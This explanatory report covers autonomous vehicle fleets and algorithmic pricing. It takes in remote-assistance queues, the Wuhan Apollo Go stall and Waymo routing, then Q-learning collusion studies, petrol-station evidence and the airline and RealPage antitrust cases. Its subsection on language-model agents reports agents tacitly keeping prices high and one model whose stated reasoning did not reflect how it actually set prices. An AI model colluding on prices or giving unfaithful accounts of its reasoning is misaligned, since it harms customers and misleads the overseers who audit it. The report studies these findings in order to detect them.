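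cars already waiting ÷ answers per minute

| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none |
| 10 | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| 20 | 200 | 5 minutes |
| 30 (surge ends) | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| 45 | 150 | 3.75 minutes |
| 60 | 0 | none |

Half an hour of requests at 25 per cent above capacity therefore causes an hour of delays. A car that requests help in the 45th minute waits almost four minutes, even though requests returned to normal 15 minutes earlier. Five more agents would have prevented the queue, and so would a software change that removed a fifth of the requests.

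The example assumes that waiting cars do not cause new requests. On a real street, a stationary car can trap another, which then sends its own request. If every 20 cars in the queue trap one more each minute, about 660 cars are waiting after half an hour instead of 300.

The larger problem is that the queue can keep growing after the surge ends. At the normal rate of 30 requests a minute, the agents can handle 10 extra ones. Once more than 200 cars are waiting, they generate more than 10 extra requests a minute, so the queue grows even if every traffic light comes back on. In this example, the queue passes 200 after about 15 minutes. It then grows until the company steps in or has no more cars on the road. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, warned of such spiralling delays in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* a few days after the blackout. He had seen companies in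 the industry with poor systems for sorting and assigning requests.

Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation with real numbers, because the number of requests per car is not public. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). All seven American companies that Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked, including Waymo, refused to disclose how often their remote staff help, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

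The damage also depends on what a vehicle does while it waits. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Senator Markey that if nobody responds to one of Aurora's driverless freight trucks, it should make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the motorway. A long queue would then delay the freight without blocking the road. Waymo also told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before an agent answers. These cars leave the queue early, so a real queue should normally grow more slowly than the one in the example.

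The same arithmetic applies to delivery robots. In Seoul, one operator can oversee more than 20 of Baemin's robots because they rarely need help at the same time. If sudden snow stopped 20 of them and each needed two minutes of attention, the last would wait 38 minutes for help. Stalled delivery robots would be less likely than robotaxis to lengthen the queue by blocking others, however, because 20 small robots spread over a district seldom get in each other's way.

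### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, failed more suddenly on 31 March 2026. Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that its cars had stopped in the road, according to Zhang (2026), in *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*. According to The Standard, a traffic officer put the number at 100 or more, and some passengers reportedly spent nearly two hours inside. Many of the cars had stopped on ring roads and elevated highways. Other vehicles rear-ended some of them, but police reported no injuries. Apollo Go had about 400 cars in the city, according to 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026), so roughly a quarter of its Wuhan fleet stopped.

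After a preliminary investigation, police blamed a "system failure", a phrase that could describe almost any cause. Two later explanations are more specific, but they conflict with each other.

The first explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a safety rule to stop where they were. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published in July by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives this explanation without naming a source. On the night of the outage, customer service staff told passengers that the network was at fault. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication breakdown more likely, according to Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*. If this is right, the lost connection was a common cause, and each car would have stopped even with no other Apollo Go car on the road.

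The second explanation is a central instruction. Drawing on reports by Nikkei Asia and Reuters, the Taiwanese outlet NOWnews wrote in *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照* that investigators had reached a preliminary finding that Baidu's own engineers, without authorisation, ordered moving cars to stop on the spot to collect data. This account is more specific about who did what, but it is second-hand and the finding was not yet final.

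Passengers' experiences fit both a lost connection and an order to stop. One man's car drove itself to the roadside after nearly two hours, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. The car may have regained its connection, or staff may have withdrawn the order. The timing of the stops would not show which happened either, since both can halt many cars within seconds.

Knowing which quarter of the fleet stopped would be more useful. If those cars had all been using the same part of the mobile network, a lost connection would be the more likely cause, especially if other companies' devices lost service there too. If they were scattered over the city but on the same list for data collection, the engineers' order would be more likely. The cars' logs could show the cause directly, because a car that received a command to stop would have a record of it, while one that lost its connection would have a gap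 in its messages from the cloud.

Baidu has not given the public such an answer. On 2 April a Wuhan transport official promised that the authorities would publish the results of the investigation, and NOWnews reported that the final report was due by the end of May. In early September, Apollo Go had still not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). The service had been suspended since 1 April. It returned in three districts at the start of August, as 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported, although some customers in one of them waited a long time without getting a car.

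The first explanation matters most to delivery companies when they choose what a vehicle should do after it loses its connection. Stopping on the spot is often acceptable on a pavement but dangerous on an elevated highway. Starship's pavement robots keep going without their data centre, so a network failure alone should not stop them all. A company's engineers could still stop any fleet that accepts their orders to stop.

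### Empty cars in an Atlanta cul-de-sac

In May 2026, residents of Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in north-west Atlanta, complained that empty Waymos kept driving in, turning round and leaving. One neighbour told WSB-TV that 50 had come through between 6 and 7 one morning. Residents had seen the first cars about two months earlier, but the large groups had appeared only in the previous couple of weeks.

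The figure of 50 is a neighbour's estimate and may refer to visits rather than cars. Ten cars passing five times each would give the same number. A WSB-TV crew that visited in mid-morning saw one Waymo, with a person in the driver's seat.

In Fox News' *Swarm of empty, driverless Waymos overrun Atlanta neighborhood*, Waymo said that it positions cars in areas where people often hail them and that it had worked with its fleet partner to address "this routing behavior". It did not explain why the cars went to a dead-end street. A central system may have sent them all to wait in the same small area. The shared routing software may have treated the cul-de-sac as a convenient place to turn round, in which case the cars acted alike because of a common cause. Or the cars may have kept moving because other Waymos had taken the places to wait, in which case they were responding to one another.

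The first two explanations seem more likely, perhaps in combination, because Waymo mentioned both positioning and routing. The public record doesn't show which is correct, and neither does the fix, because Waymo could have stopped the visits by changing where it sent the cars or by changing one entry on their shared map. The evidence also doesn't support the word "swarm" in Fox News' headline.

A resident unintentionally tested whether the cars shared information about obstructions by standing a child-safety sign in the street. The cars would not pass it, and at one point eight of them were stuck while trying to turn round. If they had shared information about the sign, as Coco's sidewalk robots do with obstructions, the later cars should have stayed away. At 50 evenly spaced visits an hour, eight cars would take more than eight minutes to arrive, ample time for a warning. But residents described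 the cars as coming in groups, so all eight may have turned into the street before the first one reached the sign. Video with accurate times would show whether they had.

Delivery robots could cause a similar nuisance if their company sent them to wait near popular restaurants before lunch. They are quieter and slower than cars, but eight of them would be harder to pass on a narrow pavement.

### Separate cars or one fleet

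Smith also noticed that some robotaxis in pictures of the San Francisco blackout were blocking others. To clear such a jam, staff may have to free the cars in a particular order. This is difficult if both the driving software and the remote staff treat each car independently.

Suppose five Waymos are lined up at a dark traffic light. Only the first can cross, but all five have asked for help. If staff answer the fifth car first, it still cannot move. Even if they answer in the right order, they may handle five requests for one problem. A system that knew where all five cars were could send the first car's request to an agent at once and hold back the other four. In the queue example, this would remove many of the extra requests that kept the queue growing.

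Cars can also trap each other without a blackout. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes a video of three Waymos blocking a residential street. Two appeared to have hit each other, and the third seemed to have stopped when it detected them. Stopping near a collision is sensible for a single car, but here it helped block the road.

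Smith presented the explanation for the stops during the blackout as speculation and offered two others. The cars might have lost their connection, or received advice from the staff and rejected it. Waymo's filing supports the idea of an overloaded queue, but it doesn't show how many of the 1,593 stops happened behind another Waymo. The cars' recordings should contain that number, but Waymo hasn't published it. Without it, Smith's argument explains how a fleet can jam itself but not how much of that evening's congestion arose this way.

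Waymo was partly defensive in its reply to the regulator, saying that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals correctly and that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's proceeding. Its representatives were more apologetic at a city hearing in March. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Sam Cooper, who manages incident response, took full responsibility for poor communication with the city that evening. Cooper said Waymo had not immediately paused the service and cancelled trips because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations.

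Waymo's changes partly treat the cars as one fleet. An internal alert now warns staff when questions about dark lights suddenly increase. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, and Chinmay Jain, a product director, told the hearing that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights. SFCTA's summary of the hearing also mentions a triage system for operational problems, but not whether it can choose which car in a line to free first. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic, so it is hard to judge whether the changes are enough.

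An error in a fleet-wide message reaches every car at once. If Baidu's engineers did order the cars in Wuhan to stop, a single decision halted about 100 of them, whereas cars that decide separately are less likely to make the same mistake at the same time. It is probably safer to use fleet-wide information to find jams and set priorities, while making sure each car can still leave the road safely without help. Bird's simulated robots also did well with a mixture of central oversight and local decisions.

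A company with a perfect view of its own fleet still could not clear every jam. Coco and Serve both run sidewalk robots in Washington. If one robot from each company met on a sidewalk too narrow for both, each company's staff would see their own robot stopped in front of an obstacle. The companies would need a shared rule for which robot should reverse and a way to exchange positions, much as Wing and Flytrex have for their flight plans.

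## Pricing programs that learn to coordinate without messages

Two delivery companies need to exchange positions when their robots meet on a narrow pavement, but they could keep their fees high without communicating. Each can see what the other charges and how its own orders change, so an investigator who read every message between them would find no evidence of price coordination.

Economists have studied this kind of coordination mainly with simulated pricing programs. In many experiments, programs that learn by trial and error settle on high prices without communicating. Researchers still disagree about why the prices stay high, and the answer affects what an investigator should test for.

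### A market with two sellers

The best-known experiment is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two sellers with similar products choose prices at the same moment, round after round. Customers buy from one of them or buy nothing. Seller 1's share of the customers is:

share₁ = e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) ÷ (e^(4(2 − *p*₁)) + e^(4(2 − *p*₂)) + 1)

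Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the prices, 2 is the quality of each product, 4 sets how strongly customers react to price, and the final 1 represents buying nothing. Each sale costs the seller 1.

Suppose the sellers are delivery companies, the prices are in dollars, and 100 customers consider ordering in each round. At two of the possible prices, the formula gives these profits:

| | B charges $1.92 | B charges $1.47 |
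|---|---|---|
| A charges $1.92 | A $33.7, B $33.7 | A $11.8, B $36.6 |
| A charges $1.47 | A $36.6, B $11.8 | A $22.2, B $22.2 |

The higher price is roughly what a monopolist owning both companies would charge. The lower price, $1.47, is the competitive one, at which neither company can earn more in that round by changing its own price alone. Whichever price B charges, A earns more in the current round by charging $1.47. If both charge $1.47, each earns $22.2 instead of the $33.7 they would each earn at the higher price.

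Repeated rounds can make a price cut unprofitable. Suppose B answers any cut by charging $1.47 for one round, A does the same, and both then return to $1.92. A gains $2.9 immediately by cutting its price but loses $11.5 in the next round. If a dollar in the next round is worth 95 cents now, that loss is worth $10.9, so the cut leaves A $8.0 worse off. Even A's best single cut, to about $1.66, gains only $7.3 immediately, which is less than the $10.9 loss. If B never responded, A would do better to undercut it in every round.

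### How the programs learn

Calvano and colleagues did not program any such response. They used Q-learning, a simple method from 1989 in which a program keeps a table of estimates. Each row stands for a pair of prices from the previous round and each column for a price the program could charge next. With 15 possible prices, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 entries. Each entry estimates the total future profit from charging that price in that situation, with later profits discounted. After each round, the program updates one entry:

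new entry = 0.85 × old entry + 0.15 × (profit this round + 0.95 × best entry in the next row)

If the old entry is 600, the profit is 33.7 and the best entry in the next row is 620, the new entry is 603.4. The program usually charges the price with the highest entry but sometimes picks one at random to learn more. In the main experiment, the probability of a random pick in round *t* was e^(−0.000004*t*), which is about one in seven after 500,000 rounds and below 2 per cent after a million.

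The researchers measured the outcome by the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A score of 0 means full competition and 1 means the monopoly outcome. The average score across 1,000 sessions was 0.85, equivalent to about $32 per company per round in the delivery example. The average score fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four.

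### Forcing one program to cut its price

High prices alone don't prove collusion, because programs that have learned badly may also overcharge. To rule this out, Calvano and colleagues removed the programs' memory of past prices, so that neither could respond to the other's price cuts. The profit gain almost disappeared. It also fell to 0.16 when they gave future profits much less weight, and up to 0.12 of the remaining gain could come from rounding to the 15 available prices.

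In an intervention test, they waited until a pair had settled, forced one program to cut its price for a single round, and then let both follow their learned strategies. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program typically dropped to about 1.54 in the next round. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the program that cut its price earned less than it would have without the cut.

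After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues saw this as a sign of punishment, since programs that were merely drifting back to their usual prices would be unlikely to cut them further first.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on 1,024 pairs of programs with learning switched off. They found the same pattern, with a one-round price cut unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs. But when they forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level, the other also responded with a price cut in 960 pairs. Deterring undercutting would hardly require a price cut in response to a rival's increase.

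With learning off, each pair of prices leads to exactly one next pair. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, all 225 starting points led to the same final price or cycle of prices, so the programs would have returned there after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found nearly the same result in 92 per cent of their sessions, but they interpreted it as a learned ability to restart cooperation.

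The strongest evidence against deterrence is that the best possible strategy against each program was calculated to earn, on average, 17.5 per cent more than the strategy the program's partner had learned. A single price cut isn't profitable, but a planned series of prices often is. The gain was still 10.4 per cent in five pairs trained until their strategies were stable, as in the original experiment. On this evidence, prices stay high mainly because the programs stop experimenting before they find a better strategy.

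Q-learning programs could still learn real deterrence under other conditions. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) derives conditions under which they adopt a grim trigger, a strategy of charging the high price until a seller departs from it, then charging the competitive price permanently. Calvano and colleagues never observed this strategy in their experiments.

The dispute is partly about definitions. These programs tacitly collude if a jointly profitable outcome is enough, but many economists use the term only when the threat of punishment keeps prices high. Customers pay the same either way, but the remedies may differ. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured prices on an index that is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price. When they paired programs from separate training runs, the index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Replacing one company's program could therefore break up the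 arrangement, at least until the new pair learned to coordinate.

The forced price cut still shows an investigator that one program's price depends on the other's. To find out whether the response is punishment, the investigator would also have to force a price rise and try longer deviations.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time since 2013. Learning software became widely available to them in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how the stations' margins (the difference between retail and wholesale prices) then changed.

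No public list shows which stations use the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, list four signs: the number of price changes a day, the speed of response to rivals, the response to oil prices, and the response to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

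Well-managed stations might be more likely to buy pricing software and more profitable even without it. To separate the effect of the software from that of good management, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted it. That share reflects support from head office, which makes adoption easier but should have little to do with the skill of one station's manager. The researchers estimated with this method that adoption raised margins by about 15 per cent.

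The increase occurred only at stations with local rivals. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with areas where none did. If the software had raised margins only by predicting demand better, stations without rivals should have benefited too.

In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins in two-station areas began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing programs, which fits programs that learn slowly. Stations in these areas also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

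This is good evidence that the software weakened competition, but it doesn't show how. The researchers did not know which product each station used. If two rivals bought the same one, its supplier could have been coordinating their prices, or the shared program could itself have made their prices move together. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) found that, in an electricity market, bids from one provider's software moved together more than bids from different providers' software. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of petrol-pricing software to separate these explanations.

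### Slow learning and poor exploration

The most practical objection to the simulations is that the programs learn too slowly. With one typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed an average of 850,000 rounds to settle, or about eight years at one round every five minutes.

Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that companies can train programs in simulations before using them. But such training has limited benefit, because a program learns to coordinate with a particular partner. When the researchers paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent. It then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

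Another objection is that the high prices come from poor exploration. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes showed that short-sighted programs reach the competitive price if they also update their estimates for prices they did not charge. Calvano and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the method of exploration matters, and that programs exploring at random do learn genuine collusion. The 2026 audit weakens this reply because its programs also explored at random and still missed profitable deviations.

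The results also depend on the market's settings. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso increased the number of available prices from 15 to 200 without adding training time, their price index fell from 0.64 to 0.23. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, a competitor that entered and left at random reduced the profit gain to below 60 per cent.

Other learning methods often lead to competitive prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven methods in a market where the cheapest seller wins every customer. One method, which favours prices it has tried less often, kept prices near the maximum when it played against itself. Of the 21 pairings without that method, 20 ended near the competitive price after ten million rounds.

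### Language-model agents

Pricing agents built on language models avoid much of the learning delay because they already have general knowledge of markets and can follow instructions in ordinary language. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) reports an early experiment in which such agents kept prices high without being told to collude. Newer research examines when this happens.

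*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) used agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open-source reasoning model. The agents could see their own prices, sales and profits, but not the demand formula. "Patient" agents had instructions to maximise long-term profit.

| Sellers in the market | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
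| Two agents with unequal access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |

Coordination weakened when the agents differed in goals, data or learning method, but not when they differed in model size. The larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Rival delivery companies would therefore be more likely to end up charging high fees if they gave similar agents similar goals and data, even if one company's model was more capable.

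How a company connects a model to the market also affects whether prices stay high. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high against copies of themselves when they set one price per round after reading the full price history, including rivals' prices. Agents moved towards competition when they received summaries of their own results and, every 25 rounds, chose a range of prices and the probability of charging each one. An auditor who examined only the model and its instructions could miss this difference.

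Reading an agent's written reasoning may not be enough to detect coordination either. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine language models. The most collusive model stated its cooperative aims accurately, but its reasoning did not faithfully reflect how it set prices. The model whose reasoning most faithfully reflected how it set prices also kept them above the competitive level.

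### Fleets that learn prices and positions

Few published simulations let rival fleets learn against each other, and none appear to be about delivery. The closest is *Competitive Multi-Operator Reinforcement Learning for Joint Pricing and Fleet Rebalancing* (Toft, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), which simulates two robotaxi companies learning what to charge in each district and where to send empty cars. The simulation uses taxi data from San Francisco, Washington and southern Manhattan. Passengers choose one of the companies or another way to travel based on price, travel time and income.

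In all three cities, fares were lower than under a monopoly. The difference was largest in San Francisco, where fares were up to 27 per cent lower. The companies' combined profit was 15.2 per cent lower than the monopolist's in San Francisco and 7.1 per cent lower in Washington, but a negligible 0.7 per cent higher in Manhattan.

These results don't rule out collusion. Calvano and colleagues' programs also charged less than a monopolist would, but still earned 85 per cent of the possible extra profit. Calculating the same measure for the taxi companies requires the profit each would earn under full competition, which Toft and colleagues do not report. They leave explicit tests of collusion to future work.

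In one experiment, hiding each company's fares from the other hardly changed profits. This suggests that the companies weren't relying on seeing each other's fares, although each could still have noticed a rival's fare cut through a fall in its own demand.

The Manhattan simulation also produced a pattern that could look like a division of territory. At the start of the simulated hour, one company was slightly cheaper in four busy districts and the other was cheaper everywhere else. Toft and colleagues describe this as selective undercutting to win customers. Forcing a fare cut in one district could help show whether the companies were competing or avoiding each other's best areas.

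*Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which language-model agents with persistent memory ran simulated companies and chose how much of several goods to produce. They divided the market by specialising in different goods, without sending each other messages. Delivery companies could divide districts in a similar way, but giving up a district is harder than dropping a good from a production plan, because a company already has robots, batteries and repair staff there.

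The pricing results would apply to delivery only if the companies' own software controlled fees or territories and learned from the outcomes. If a food platform sets the fee and assigns the orders, the robot companies have little to coordinate on. Each company would also need to notice its rival's changes quickly. An app can show a new fee at once, but a company may need days of watching to establish that a competitor has stopped serving a street.

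The companies' programs would also have to interact often enough to learn. A Q-learning program that chose its territories once a week would need more than 16,000 years to complete 850,000 rounds. Training in simulation or using language-model agents could shorten this, but only if the learned behavior carried over to the actual rival and city.

Finally, each fleet would need enough spare vehicles to serve the customers it could win with a lower price. A company whose robots are all busy gains little by undercutting its rival and can't punish that rival effectively. In Toft and colleagues' simulations, when one company had nine times as many cars as the other, the smaller one charged about 18 per cent more. High fees from a small fleet may therefore reflect a shortage of vehicles, and an investigator would have to rule that out before suspecting collusion.

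## Airlines and landlords accused of coordinating through shared data

The pricing programs in the economists' simulations could not send each other proposals. Airlines and landlords in the United States had shared databases, and the Department of Justice accused both groups of using them to coordinate prices. The databases also had legitimate uses: the airlines' supplied travel agents with current fares, and the landlords' helped them forecast demand for their flats. Rival drone companies have an even better reason to share data, since it keeps their aircraft apart, but they could also use it to coordinate prices.

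### Fares that nobody could buy yet

In the late 1980s, almost every American airline sent its fares to the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), which the large airlines owned. ATP passed them on to the other airlines and to the reservation systems that travel agents used. According to the court papers in the Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994), each entry contained the price, the conditions, the permitted routes and up to two footnotes.

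A footnote could give a first ticket date, when the fare was due to go on sale, or a last ticket date, when it was due to end. Each footnote had a short code, such as "A" or "32". Airlines could move the dates or withdraw a fare whenever they liked. They ran programs that sorted each day's changes by date and code across all routes. Travel agents saw only one route at a time and did not see the codes.

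In December 1992 the US Department of Justice sued eight airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP). It alleged that an airline wanting higher fares would enter them with a first ticket date some weeks away. A rival could agree by entering the same fares and date, or make a counter-offer by entering different ones. The airlines postponed the date until all the significant competitors had agreed, then all raised their fares on the same day. The department identified more than 50 such agreements, covering hundreds of routes.

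Because these proposed price rises were set for a future date, a company lost nothing by announcing one if it cancelled in time. In Calvano and colleagues' simulated market, a company that raises its price from the competitive level to the monopoly level while its rivals do not loses almost half its profit for as long as the rise lasts.

### The records from Dallas, Chicago and Atlanta

One episode from April 1989 shows how the department built its case. American Airlines offered discounts on a few daily flights between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta then offered the same discounts on all its flights on that route. American matched Delta, but with a last ticket date only days away. It also entered a version of the discount limited to two flights, with a first ticket date in the future.

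At the same time, American entered discounts between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's main airports. These had the same prices, footnote code and last ticket date as American's Dallas–Chicago fares. Delta withdrew its broad discount and entered one limited to two flights. American then removed the Atlanta discounts before their last ticket date. For many travellers, the price of a return ticket between Dallas and Chicago rose by up to $138.

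The database history shows who moved first and which fares carried the same code, but Delta might have had its own reasons to end the discount. Internal documents made that less likely by showing that Delta had understood a competitor's signal. A Delta pricing employee had noticed the matching prices and footnotes and called the Atlanta fares an "obvious retaliation". A Continental employee explained that airlines could keep delaying an increase "until we have the full cooperation" of the others.

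The department also checked whether the dates were useful to passengers, and found that they were wrong 54 per cent of the time. In 28 per cent of cases, the fare was still on sale at least 15 days after its stated end date. An airline that wanted to warn customers of a price rise would presumably have kept to its dates more often.

The department never had to prove its case at trial. United and USAir settled when the department filed the complaint, and the other six airlines and ATP settled in March 1994. None admitted wrongdoing, and American maintained that its pricing had been legal.

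### What the airlines could still do

For ten years, the settlement banned first ticket dates and allowed last ticket dates mainly for sales advertised to the public. Airlines could not use codes to link fares on different routes, or enter a fare solely to signal their plans. ATP could not show airlines fare changes before sending those changes to the reservation systems.

The settlement left the database running, and airlines could still respond to each other's public fares. When American's lawyer asked about specific cases, the department said an airline could raise its fares on Friday and withdraw the increase on Sunday if its rivals hadn't followed. This was permissible even if it became a regular pattern and the rivals often did follow. The department also allowed an airline to answer a rival's $101 fare with a $101 fare on a route important to that rival.

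These practices look much like the ones in the complaint, and fares could still rise as a result. The difference was that customers could buy tickets at the higher fares, which made each increase a real offer as well as a signal. For at least a day, the airline that raised its fares risked losing sales to the others.

### Parallel conduct and agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not prohibit high prices or parallel conduct, the legal term for competitors acting alike without an agreement. Parallel conduct includes much of what economists call tacit collusion, so pricing programs that learn to keep prices high without shared data may not break this law.

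An agreement need not be written or spoken, and courts can infer one from circumstances. But they require more than similar behaviour, because competitors often have a common reason to act alike, such as a rise in fuel prices, and because responding to a rival's price is a normal part of competition. If matching prices were illegal in itself, a company could break the law by matching a price cut.

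The Supreme Court applied this reasoning to territories in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Customers had accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's areas. The court ruled that the companies' parallel behaviour was not enough for the lawsuit to proceed, because each could have had its own reasons to stay in its area. Two robot companies that both avoid Mill Street would have the same defence. An investigator would need more evidence, such as messages between the companies, or proof that one gave up profitable deliveries when doing so made sense only if the other did the same.

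The type of agreement also determines what the government has to prove. An agreement to fix prices is illegal whatever its effects. For an agreement to exchange information, courts weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. The department accused the airlines of both. The inaccurate ticket dates mattered mostly to the information-exchange claim, because they suggested that passengers gained little from the exchange.

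### How RealPage's software set rents

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents. By its own estimate, it has at least 80 per cent of the American market for such software. The Department of Justice and several states sued it in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. The amended complaint, *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), describes two main products, YieldStar and its successor AI Revenue Management, which set rents for about three million flats.

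Landlords who used RealPage's pricing software shared data that was updated every night. The data included each flat's features, its rent after discounts, and the length and status of its lease. RealPage also received the number of people who had visited a building or applied to live there. Through its other products, RealPage had access to confidential data on more than 16 million flats.

According to the complaint, the newer program used competitors' private data at three stages:

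- RealPage trained its forecasting models on millions of leases and applications, usually three or four times a year.
- Each night, the program recommended a rent for every type of flat in a building. It used competitors' leases to work out the local range of rents and to estimate how many tenants a rent increase would drive away.
- It then adjusted the price of each flat and lease length, partly according to when competitors' leases would expire.

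The program could recommend rents above the range that local competitors charged, but never below it. If competitors' rents for similar flats ran from $1,500 to $1,900, for example, it could recommend $1,950 but not $1,450, even for a building with many empty flats. If competitors' rents rose, it could recommend an increase even when supply and demand in the landlord's own building were balanced.

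Landlords could reject a recommendation, but the data on competitors' leases still affected the prices of individual flats. The program also used data from similar buildings when a building had too little history of its own. One of the largest landlords relied on such data at more than 80 per cent of its properties. Two competing buildings that drew on the same sources would get increasingly similar estimates of demand, and therefore similar rents.

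A RealPage vice-president said landlords who used the software were likely to "move in unison versus against each other". A manager at Greystar, the largest American landlord, testified that she understood competing landlords' data went into a single pool. This evidence concerns what the landlords knew, which could not be established from the rents alone.

### RealPage's defence and the 2025 settlement

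RealPage denies that its software harmed renters. Its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, told The Independent, in *DOJ touts victory for renters as deal is reached over ‘secret algorithm’*, that the data were aggregated and anonymised. He argued that including actual rents, which are typically lower than advertised ones, had led to lower rents and fewer empty flats. This is plausible for a landlord who would otherwise have copied advertised prices, but it doesn't explain why the program needed a firm lower limit and a soft upper one.

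In a separate case in New Jersey, RealPage and several landlords argued that the state had not plausibly alleged any agreement among the landlords, according to Octus. Each landlord had a contract with RealPage, but not necessarily with the others. Lawyers call this kind of alleged conspiracy "hub-and-spoke", with the software company as the hub. It is difficult to show that the competitors also agreed with one another.

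The judge let the claims against most of the landlords proceed. Koenig (2026) reported in *RealPage And Most Landlords Must Face NJ's Antitrust Claims* that New Jersey had alleged all but one of the landlords largely handed their pricing decisions to RealPage. How far a company follows the shared program can therefore matter as much as the data it supplies. At this stage, however, a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if true.

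RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms:

- When the software calculates a rent, it generally may not use competitors' private data. One exception lets a building with too little history borrow data from a different metropolitan area.
- Data for training the models must be at least 12 months old and must not come from leases still in force.
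- Existing models may not distinguish areas smaller than a state, and new ones may not distinguish areas within the country at all.
- If the software can go 5 per cent above the upper limit, it must be able to go 5 per cent below the lower one. Each landlord sets the percentage.
- A monitor checks compliance for at least three years, and the government can inspect the software's code.

The code inspection matters because no one could tell from rents alone whether the company had complied. Landlords in one city face the same demand, so their rents would tend to move together either way.

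### Where the RealPage litigation stands

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The settlement covers only the federal government's claims against RealPage. *Rent-pricing case moves forward* (Oregon Business Report, 2026) lists nine states that are still suing. Perlman (2026) reported on 1 October that the court had refused to dismiss their case (*DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't End States' Antitrust Claims*).

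Renters sued separately in Tennessee. On 15 October 2026 the court there approved settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and management companies, who deny wrongdoing. According to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*, the payments take account of estimated overcharges of 2 to 13 per cent, depending on the local market. The renters' claims against RealPage and the remaining defendants continue, and the court has not ruled on whether anyone broke the law.

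In September, RealPage won a preliminary injunction against a New York law banning such software, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The judge found the company "marginally" likely to succeed in its argument that the law restricts free speech.

### Which fleet data would worry a competition authority

Airlines could sell tickets without telling each other next month's fares, and landlords could let flats without knowing their neighbours' discounts. Drone companies cannot keep their aircraft apart without knowing where the others will be in the next few minutes. Some of the data that fleets exchange or could exchange are therefore easier to justify than others:

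| Data | Needed to keep vehicles apart? | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks of airspace with start and end times | Yes | Roughly where customers live and when they order |
| Version number and status of a flight plan | Yes | How often flights change or never take off |
| Address of the traffic service | Yes, to request the details | Often, which company is flying |
| Obstacles on a pavement | Useful, but not essential | Which streets the company serves |
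| Idle vehicles and waiting orders | No | Whether the company could take on more customers |
| Fees and discounts | No | Prices, including private offers |
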